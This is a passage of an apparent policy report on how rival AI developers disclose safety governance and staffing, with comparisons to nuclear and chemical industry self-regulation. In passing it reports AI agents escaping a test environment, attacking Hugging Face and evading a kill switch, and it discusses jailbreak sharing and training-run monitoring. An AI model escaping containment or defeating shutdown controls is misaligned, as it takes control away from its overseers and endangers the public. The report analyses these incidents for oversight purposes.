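A coordinated delay could qualify, but other developers might not learn about it. The bill would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret from the public, so a third developer that was rushing because it feared the first two would have no official notice that they had slowed down.

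### Whether safety cooperation would entrench the largest developers

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that an exemption would strengthen the industry's largest companies, PYMNTS reports. In a related accusation in October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

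These exchanges could harm competition even if the large developers are sincere. Suppose they compare their practices and conclude that a responsible company needs at least 100 safety staff, a board committee and several embedded evaluators. A developer with 5,000 employees could meet the staffing requirement with 2% of its workforce, while one with 200 employees would need half. Customers might then treat the smaller company as unsafe, even if its models were less dangerous than the larger company's.

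Regulation could make this disadvantage permanent. If the largest companies could legally design safety standards together, and the government then required everyone to follow them, a newcomer would have to meet rules written by its competitors. This is why Ferguson objected to combining regulation with an exemption. But if the leaders slowed down voluntarily, smaller companies would have a chance to catch up, unless the government made them slow down too.

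Private exchanges could also give members an advantage over outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum includes no startups or smaller companies, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member either. If Forum members shared their testing methods only with each other, outsiders would have to repeat the work at their own expense. Excluding them would also weaken the safety argument for exchanges, since members would still know little about the outsiders and might rush to compete with them.

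Defenders of cooperation can answer most of these concerns by proposing limits on what companies share and who can receive it. Companies could publish their release procedures, or offer them on equal terms to any developer willing to disclose its own. They could exclude pay, hiring plans and release dates from their exchanges, and leave every company free to make its own decisions. They could also keep written records, which would help an investigator find out whether a conversation about safety had turned to wages or product launches.

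Smaller developers might even gain from clearer rules. Just Security points out that they have less money for legal advice and fewer existing ways to cooperate, and that the Banks–Schiff exemption would also be open to them. But permission to join an exchange is of little use to a company that cannot afford to meet its standards. Those standards could depend on how dangerous a company's models are instead of on its size, for example by requiring enough qualified staff to run the necessary tests rather than a fixed headcount.

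## What developers have disclosed about governance and staffing

Competition law leaves rival developers fairly free to tell one another who can stop a release or how many safety staff they had last year, but the main channel they have built for exchanging information covers neither. They learn about each other's governance and staffing mostly from public documents, interviews and people who have quit.

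### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share certain information with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. The Forum's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists the same categories and links to updates as recent as May 2026.

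None of the categories covers who makes safety decisions at a company or how many people work on safety. A member could regularly report new jailbreaks without disclosing whether its safety team can delay a launch.

While setting up its information exchange, the Forum notified researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and about OpenAI's threat reports. Members now share information confidentially, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting attacks and fixing a company's own weaknesses.

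Suppose Alder finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a dangerous virus. It could pass the prompt to Birch, which could test it on its own model and train that model to refuse. Birch could also change its release procedure, because one permitted use is to inform a company's "internal policies, governance frameworks, and compliance procedures". But telling Alder about the new procedure would not fit any of the three categories.

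In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared information in all three, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The May brief added that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of exchanges, identifies the members that contributed, or describes a flaw that one company fixed after a warning from another. Some secrecy is sensible because attackers can use a published jailbreak, but publishing the number of warnings would not help them attack a model.

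Members know more than outsiders do. A company that keeps receiving useful warnings from a rival learns that the rival has people who can find serious flaws and is willing to help a competitor fix them. The warnings are indirect evidence about staffing that is hard to fake. A rival that sends no warnings is harder to interpret, because it may have found no flaws, lack the staff to look for them, or prefer not to share them.

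The May brief calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent" and warns that it loses value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. An exchange of this kind may therefore strengthen existing trust between companies, but it is a poor way to create it. So far the Forum has limited the exchange to its six members, though it plans a trial with other frontier developers.

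The Forum's members exchange information about capabilities of concern, even though news about capability can make a close and hostile race riskier. They leave out facts about vetoes, which are nearly harmless to share. The danger may be small in practice, since a member can warn that models can help with cyberattacks without revealing how far ahead it is.

Security experts outside the Forum have similar priorities. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research ranked possible improvements to AI security. They put information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, but they meant sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. They put protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh in importance. These security audits could also cover governance. Some of the paper's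 authors work for a company that sells such audits.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70% of cases on some tests. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

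These tests examined how models behaved, so neither company learned who at the other had approved a model's release or how many people had tested the model beforehand. But each learned that the other would let a competitor publish unflattering results, which a company with much to hide would be reluctant to do.

In September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding version. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relays a report by The Information that each would get access to the other's commercial models through an API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model. Each would look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behavior, and neither would keep the data it collected. As of September 22 they had not completed the agreement, and its terms could still change.

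A contract would make it harder for a company to withdraw access if the results were embarrassing. However, the reported terms cover only commercial models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released. A company can also learn a good deal about a rival's commercial model by paying to use it. It knows less about how the rival handles models still in training, and this depends much more on governance and staffing.

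### The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In September 2026, Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, and compared the effort to cooperation between airlines. His statement is the main public evidence of talks among all three companies. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to questions, and the Bloomberg article in Claims Journal contained no details of what the companies had told one another. Lehane's remarks don't show whether the talks covered governance.

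In October an interviewer asked Altman about bringing together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google to discuss common safety measures. "I think that will happen," he replied, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. His answer suggests the five leaders had not yet held such a meeting.

Altman and Brockman then proposed shared safety standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate before their models passed an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December 1, describes their argument. OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which somewhat weakened its competitive position. It cited this as an example of making safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply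 comparable standards.

OpenAI was arguing for common standards, so it had a reason to emphasize how little it knew. Even so, its statement would be odd if Anthropic and Google had fully described their practices to it. By then the Forum's agreement was 20 months old, and the three-way talks had begun at least three months earlier.

OpenAI had published the history of its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It hoped this would help the industry agree on a common measure of progress. The scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that they are hard to compare between laboratories. A rival can use the scores to estimate how fast OpenAI's models are improving, but not how carefully the company is handling those models.

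### What safety frameworks reveal about who decides

AI developers learn about their rivals' governance mainly from published safety frameworks. Three developers' 2025 frameworks differ in how clearly they identify the person who makes the final decision.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees that reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A rival can infer that the safety group has no veto, and that a careful decision depends on the chief executive or on directors willing to overrule him.

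Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and requires them to share it with the board and a trust that helps choose directors. Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as the officer in October 2024. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 names three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning level, but does not specify which council's decision would prevail if they disagreed.

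These disclosures are useful because a rival can compare them with later events. If OpenAI released a model against its advisory group's recommendation and an employee revealed this, outsiders would know who had made the decision. But the frameworks describe a procedure and give little information about the people available to carry it out. For example, they do not disclose even roughly how many analysts support the Safety Advisory Group.

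### What the law requires, and who can read it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these voluntary disclosures mandatory. Its main rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to ensure they follow it. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and explain their reasons within 30 days.

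SB 53 does not require a company to identify the person who can stop a release, describe its reporting lines or say how many safety staff it has. A company could probably comply by briefly describing a committee. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company implements its framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they generally have to explain what kind of information they removed.

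Companies can also write one document for the regulator and another for themselves. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic produced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A company may have innocent reasons to separate its legal duties from its more ambitious aims. But a rival has to interpret two documents, and the one that best describes how Anthropic makes decisions may not be the one the state can most easily enforce.

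The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers governance and staffing in more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assign responsibility for serious risks at several levels, from the managers who own a risk to the board committee or independent body that oversees them. Signatories must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but the Code sets no minimum for any of these and no common way of measuring them.

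The full documents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. If Birch signs the Code, a European official may learn how it has divided responsibility for safety, while Alder may see a page or two with the sensitive parts removed. California requires companies to disclose less detail, but rivals can read what they disclose.

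At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Amodei notes that it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Each company knows that the others signed, which gives them a little of the common knowledge that cooperation needs. However, the companies have only promised to make these arrangements in the future, and a company that never does faces no legal penalty.

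### Channels for employees' concerns

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let certain employees who work on safety risks report those risks anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how it is responding, and it must normally inform its officers and directors of such reports every quarter. It may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

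Outsiders knew very little about such channels before the law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, has independent experts grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition graded seven companies on six subjects, one of which was governance and accountability. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after reports about its restrictive exit agreements. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, again a C+.

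The grades are a small panel's judgments, based on evidence that comes partly from the companies. A low grade for governance may mean that a company has weak arrangements or that it has published little about good ones. A rival can learn more from the text of a whistleblowing policy, especially its terms on whether employees can go to a regulator and whether former employees are protected.

SB 53 now requires every large developer in California to have an anonymous reporting channel, so having one no longer distinguishes a careful company from a careless one. The number of reports received and the number that led to a change would be more informative, but the law does not require companies to publish either.

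### Anthropic's staffing figures

Developers released several staffing figures in the second half of 2026, all describing changes in staffing. In August Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Reliability can mean keeping a service online, which matters to customers but does little to prevent a dangerous model from escaping control. The announcement would mean much less to a worried rival if 100 of the engineers went to reliability than if 100 went to security, and the rival can't tell from the total how they were divided.

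Anthropic gave more detail in November, when it also delayed training its next models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams responsible for pre-training (in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text), reinforcement learning, and running finished models. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

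The statement is a more credible signal because these employees are senior people from the teams that build Anthropic's next model, and a company that cares only about speed would not want to move them. But Anthropic was postponing pre-training anyway, so some of them may have had less to do. It also gave no date for their return, so a rival cannot tell whether they will still be working on safety after training starts in January.

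Anthropic also left out the totals, so a rival cannot tell how large an increase 100 more people would be. It would be half if 200 people did this work before November, but only a tenth if 1,000 did. A rival also cannot add 150, several dozen and 100 to get the growth in safety staff, because the announcements cover different kinds of work and some people may have moved more than once.

Security staffing is especially hard to interpret. Security staff make it harder for a criminal or a hostile state to steal a powerful model, which benefits everyone, but they also protect the company's trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, says it plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithms. A developer with no interest in public safety would still want many of these people. Anthropic's statement that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems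 is also hard to interpret, because the number does not show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* notes that the November announcement came two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Having public shareholders gives the company a stronger reason to be accurate, since they can sue over misleading statements, and also a wider audience to impress.

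### OpenAI's computing figures

OpenAI has described its shift towards safety mostly in terms of computing power. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% more computing power.

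OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a different figure in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on September 30. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the interview, Chen said OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. He also said that the company now monitored all its training runs, where it had previously monitored only deployed models, and that its research and security teams now communicated more clearly and handed work over faster.

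Both figures could be right. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of computing power and uses 25 for the runs it monitors. An overhead of 20% on those runs is 5 units, or 5% of the total. If the monitored runs use 50 units, the overhead is 10 units, or 10%. Monitoring alone could therefore account for the whole shift Chen described, without any additional computing power for alignment research. It could account for much less if the 20% applies to only a few runs.

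Chen gave a range of 5–10 percentage points for the increase, so the upper end is twice the lower. He did not give a starting level, a total or any indication of how long the shift will last. OpenAI has promised at least 20% of its computing resources for safety measures, but nobody can tell from his figures whether it has reached that level. The Superalignment pledge had a similar flaw, although it did cover a fixed period of four years.

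An outside assessor could resolve some of this. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR may be able to say whether the monitoring happens and how well it works. To produce a company-wide figure, an assessor would need access to OpenAI's computing budget and a definition of safety work that other developers also used.

### What former employees and journalists have disclosed

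Some of the most informative accounts of governance in 2026 came from news reporting rather than from the companies. The New York Times reported that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees warned executives, including Brockman, that the company was not properly monitoring its models during training. If the report is right, employees were able to raise the problem with people senior enough to fix it, but the executives did not act in time, which no safety framework would show.

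OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company keeps improving its security, recognizes that it needs to move faster, and has held back models that do not meet its safety standards. Chen attributed the known escapes to a few models and a flawed testing procedure in May and June that OpenAI has since dropped. The Australian government said that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. That figure is a rare measurement of how a developer's procedures worked under pressure.

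David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left the company in October after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarizes his argument that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear, with far less backup and rigor than the nuclear or aviation industry. Robinson cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He thought perhaps he should have stayed to argue for change, but considered this almost impossible because the company was moving so fast.

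Robinson held a senior job close to the subject, so his departure is stronger evidence about OpenAI than an ordinary resignation would be. But it reflects the judgment of one person who had decided to leave, and colleagues who stayed may disagree. Rivals also get more of this kind of information about companies whose staff feel free to speak. Such a company may look worse than one whose staff are afraid to speak, even if it is safer.

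### The study of the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* offers a broader comparison of 16 companies that had signed eight commitments on AI safety, security and trust in 2023 or 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 scores, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with the other researchers.

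The scores are based only on information that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. A company therefore scored zero on an indicator if it broke a commitment or kept it without publishing adequate evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last at 13%.

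Five of the indicators are close to the subject of disclosure between rivals.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | Public evidence of sharing beyond ordinary publication |
| Shares information with governments | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 | All had joined the institute's consortium |
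| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership in the Frontier Model Forum |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 | Google and Inflection had published enough about their teams' role or authority |

OpenAI missed only five indicators in total and was one of the nine companies that met the indicator for sharing with other companies. This result predates the Frontier Model Forum's agreement by three months, so it reflects earlier and looser forms of sharing. Membership in a forum also guarantees little. Every company belonged to one, but the researchers found evidence that risk information passed through a forum for fewer than half of them.

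The indicator most relevant to governance and staffing covers trust and safety teams. To meet it, a company had to identify the team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Fourteen of the 16 companies did not meet it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest overall scores. It is the only one of the 30 indicators that covers a safety team's resources or authority, but it does not directly measure the staff who test models for catastrophic risks, since trust and safety teams often deal with abusive users and harmful content.

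The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest totals, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may encourage companies to disclose more, but the members are also mostly large companies with more staff to write reports, and several of the others do not build frontier models. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They suggest, for example, that six months after signing, each company publish a report on what it did and whether it would have done the same without the commitment. Such reports would have made the staffing announcements of 2026 much easier to interpret.

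### Who disclosed what, and who checked it

Most of what rivals can read about a developer's governance and staffing still comes from the developer itself, and outsiders check the staffing information least often.

| Item | Who disclosed it | Audience | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Frontier Model Forum members | Other members | None reported; the Forum describes the results itself |
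| Safety tests of released models, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The public | Each company tested the other's models |
| Safety talks, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the public knows only that they took place | None reported |
| Who approves a release | Developers, in safety frameworks | The public | Researchers grade the documents but rarely see the decisions |
| Internal governance practices under SB 53 | Large developers | The public, with some redactions | California's attorney general can act against false statements |
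| Responsibility and resources under the EU Code | Developers that signed it | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The AI Office can ask for more information |
| Whistleblowing policy | OpenAI, by July 2025 | The public | The AI Safety Index reviewed the policy |
| Staff moved to safety and security, 2026 | Anthropic | The public | None reported |
| 5–10% of computing power moved to safety, 2026 | OpenAI | The public | None reported for the figure; METR is assessing some of the monitoring |
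| Employees' warnings about monitoring | Journalists | The public | The New York Times reported them; no public audit |

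## What other industries and cooperation experiments show

AI developers have published too few staffing figures, over too short a time, to show whether sharing their practices with rivals makes them more careful. Two older industries have decades of experience with similar schemes. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every company's plants. After a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a code of conduct that left each company to report on itself. INPO has a good reputation, although its effect is hard to measure. Studies of Responsible Care found no reduction in pollution, and some found an increase.

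### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member, according to INPO, which has 22 members. The industry pays for it, and the companies' own leaders oversee it. An older account of its governance, in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, describes a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from member companies. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

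About every two years, INPO sends a team to inspect each plant, including experienced people from other operators. For around two weeks, the team watches staff at work, interviews them and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. It then reports the plant's strengths and weaknesses to its managers and chief executive. INPO scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 4. The company plans how to fix the problems, and later inspectors check whether it fixed them.

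The public does not see the results. Other plants receive the lessons, usually without the name of the plant that had the problem, but chief executives learn more. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes an annual meeting where they saw each company's score by name, so an executive whose plant had done badly had to face peers who knew it.

A good score can also lower a plant's insurance premium. Operators insure their plants against damage through NEIL, a mutual insurer they own, so a careless member can cost the others money. NEIL (2020) states in a presentation that each plant "should present approximately the same risk". Devanney, a critic of the NRC who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

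Operators also share the cost of harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own liability insurance.

INPO is backed by the NRC, a regulator that can close a plant and that Rees called the "gorilla in the closet". The NRC spends thousands of hours a year inspecting each reactor, and a reactor in its lowest performance category must shut down. The institute normally keeps its findings confidential, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

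Unlike an AI developer reading what its competitors have disclosed so far, a nuclear operator does not have to rely on a rival's description of its own safety department, because experienced people from other companies have watched that department work.

### What the nuclear safety record shows

In its 2025 assessments, the NRC placed 90 of 95 American reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The other five were in the second category because each had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

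These results do not show how much INPO contributed. Every operator belongs to it, so researchers have no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies improved their training and equipment. Meltdowns were rare before 1979 too, so their absence since then is weak evidence for any single cause.

Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" but gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants. He also credits a research institute, a trade association and the insurers.

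### The chemical industry's code of conduct

Chemical companies had a similar reason to cooperate. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended management practices.

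The codes resemble a governance and staffing disclosure. They required companies to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but they set no limits on pollution. A company could truthfully report that it had the right people and procedures while polluting as much as before. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

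King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The program had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since some are much more poisonous than others. They also estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by the difference between its actual and expected emissions. This let them compare members with non-members without judging a plant to be badly run just because it was large.

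Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join. Members then improved slightly more slowly than non-members, with a yearly difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had joined or left. They therefore warn against concluding that the program did harm, but are more confident that it did not help. Their model also explains only a small part of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

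They suggest membership worked as a "smoke screen". If every member can point to the same codes, customers and campaigners struggle to tell which companies are making an effort. A careless company can join, escape some of the pressure and do less. A rival that took membership as a sign of care would have been mistaken, because dirtier companies were more likely to be members.

### A better test of who joined and why

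Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members for reasons unrelated to the program. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution might join to get advice. Its slow progress would then make the program look less effective than it was.

To deal with this problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* uses the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all its plants at once. Suppose a company joins because local officials put pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nobody there put pressure on it, so changes in the Louisiana plant's emissions are better evidence of what membership does. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

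An early draft covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and in several of the analyses it raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The estimates differed considerably between the two versions, but neither found an average benefit.

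The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both estimates showed a reduction, even though nobody outside the companies was checking their compliance.

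This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and is hard to hide, while ordinary pollution mostly harms other people. If so, sharing good practice works best when companies already want to prevent the harm and need to know how. AI developers might readily copy a rival's method for protecting their own systems from damage by agents, but they would have less reason to copy an expensive precaution that mainly protects outsiders.

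### Adding outside certification

The chemical association later added the outside checks that Responsible Care had lacked. From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to inspect their headquarters and some of their plants. Every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007 and must renew its certification every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at plants outside the program. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar analysis of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

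Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but what the auditors checked suggests why there may have been little to find. A company had to show that it had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but it did not have to reach any particular level of emissions, according to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Government rules had also caught up with much of the program, covering 75% of its original requirements by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

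Certification has looked more useful in other programs. Two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Vidovic and colleagues consider these studies the most systematic. Responsible Care modeled its audits on ISO 14001, so the same kind of check can apparently succeed in one program and fail in another.

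According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell whether the program caused the reduction.

The lesson for AI developers is to be careful about what an evaluator certifies. Confirming that a company has a safety committee and a written release procedure is roughly what the chemical auditors did, while checking whether the committee stopped a dangerous release is closer to an INPO inspection.

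### Why the two schemes differed

Inspection, sanctions, shared damage and weak rivalry for customers could each explain why INPO seems to have worked better.

| Possible cause | INPO | Responsible Care | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Teams that include other operators' staff inspect and score every plant | No outside audits required until 2005; auditors then checked management systems | Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI on terms each company negotiated |
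| Sanctions | Embarrassment, higher premiums and, through the NRC, closure | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Lawsuits, and fines in California for false statements |
| Shared damage from one accident | Public distrust and shared insurance costs | Public distrust | Some public distrust, but no shared insurance |
| Little rivalry for customers | Yes, when INPO began | No | No |

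Inspection cannot be the full explanation, because Responsible Care added outside audits without a measurable improvement. Its quality may still matter a great deal. INPO's teams watch people do dangerous work and know from experience what good work looks like. METR's team at Anthropic is the nearest AI equivalent, since it has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. But METR does not score every developer by one standard, and rival chief executives do not meet to compare the results.

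King and Lenox favor sanctions as the explanation. They propose that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. A trade association is badly placed to impose these penalties because it depends on its members and antitrust law limits how far it can punish them. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly writes that effective programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks.

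Offshore oil gives this view some support. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The work was dangerous in both places, so the commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. The US government had adopted many safety standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbying group. Industry officials told the commission that these standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could easily meet.

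AI developers face weaker sanctions than nuclear operators. American companies need no license to train a model, and no regulator inspects them for thousands of hours a year. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered by SB 53's main rules. Lawsuits could cost companies more, but only after the harm has happened.

Shared damage explains why both industries acted, but it explains less about why their results differed. Three Mile Island and Bhopal each harmed companies that were not involved in the accident. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a failure harms the whole industry, individual companies are tempted to leave the effort to others. A small chemical company, one of 1,500, could reasonably think its own conduct would not change the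 industry's reputation. A nuclear operator had far fewer peers and shared the insurance bill with them.

Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, so each has a larger effect on the industry's reputation. But the attack on Hugging Face has not hurt them all equally. California, for example, sued only OpenAI. A developer that expects to gain a disgraced rival's customers has less reason to help that rival avoid an accident. If all frontier developers had to share the cost of a large accident, as reactor owners do, each would have a financial reason to care about the others' staffing and procedures.

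Weak rivalry probably made INPO easier to create. When it began, most nuclear companies were utilities that sold power in a fixed area at regulated prices. A utility could close a reactor for repairs, or teach a neighbor to run a plant better, without losing customers to a competitor. In the terms of the Alder and Birch example, a company lost very little by being the only careful one. INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so an established scheme may withstand more rivalry than a new one.

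This is the condition AI developers most clearly lack, so they would be trying to start an organization like INPO in circumstances closer to the chemical industry's.

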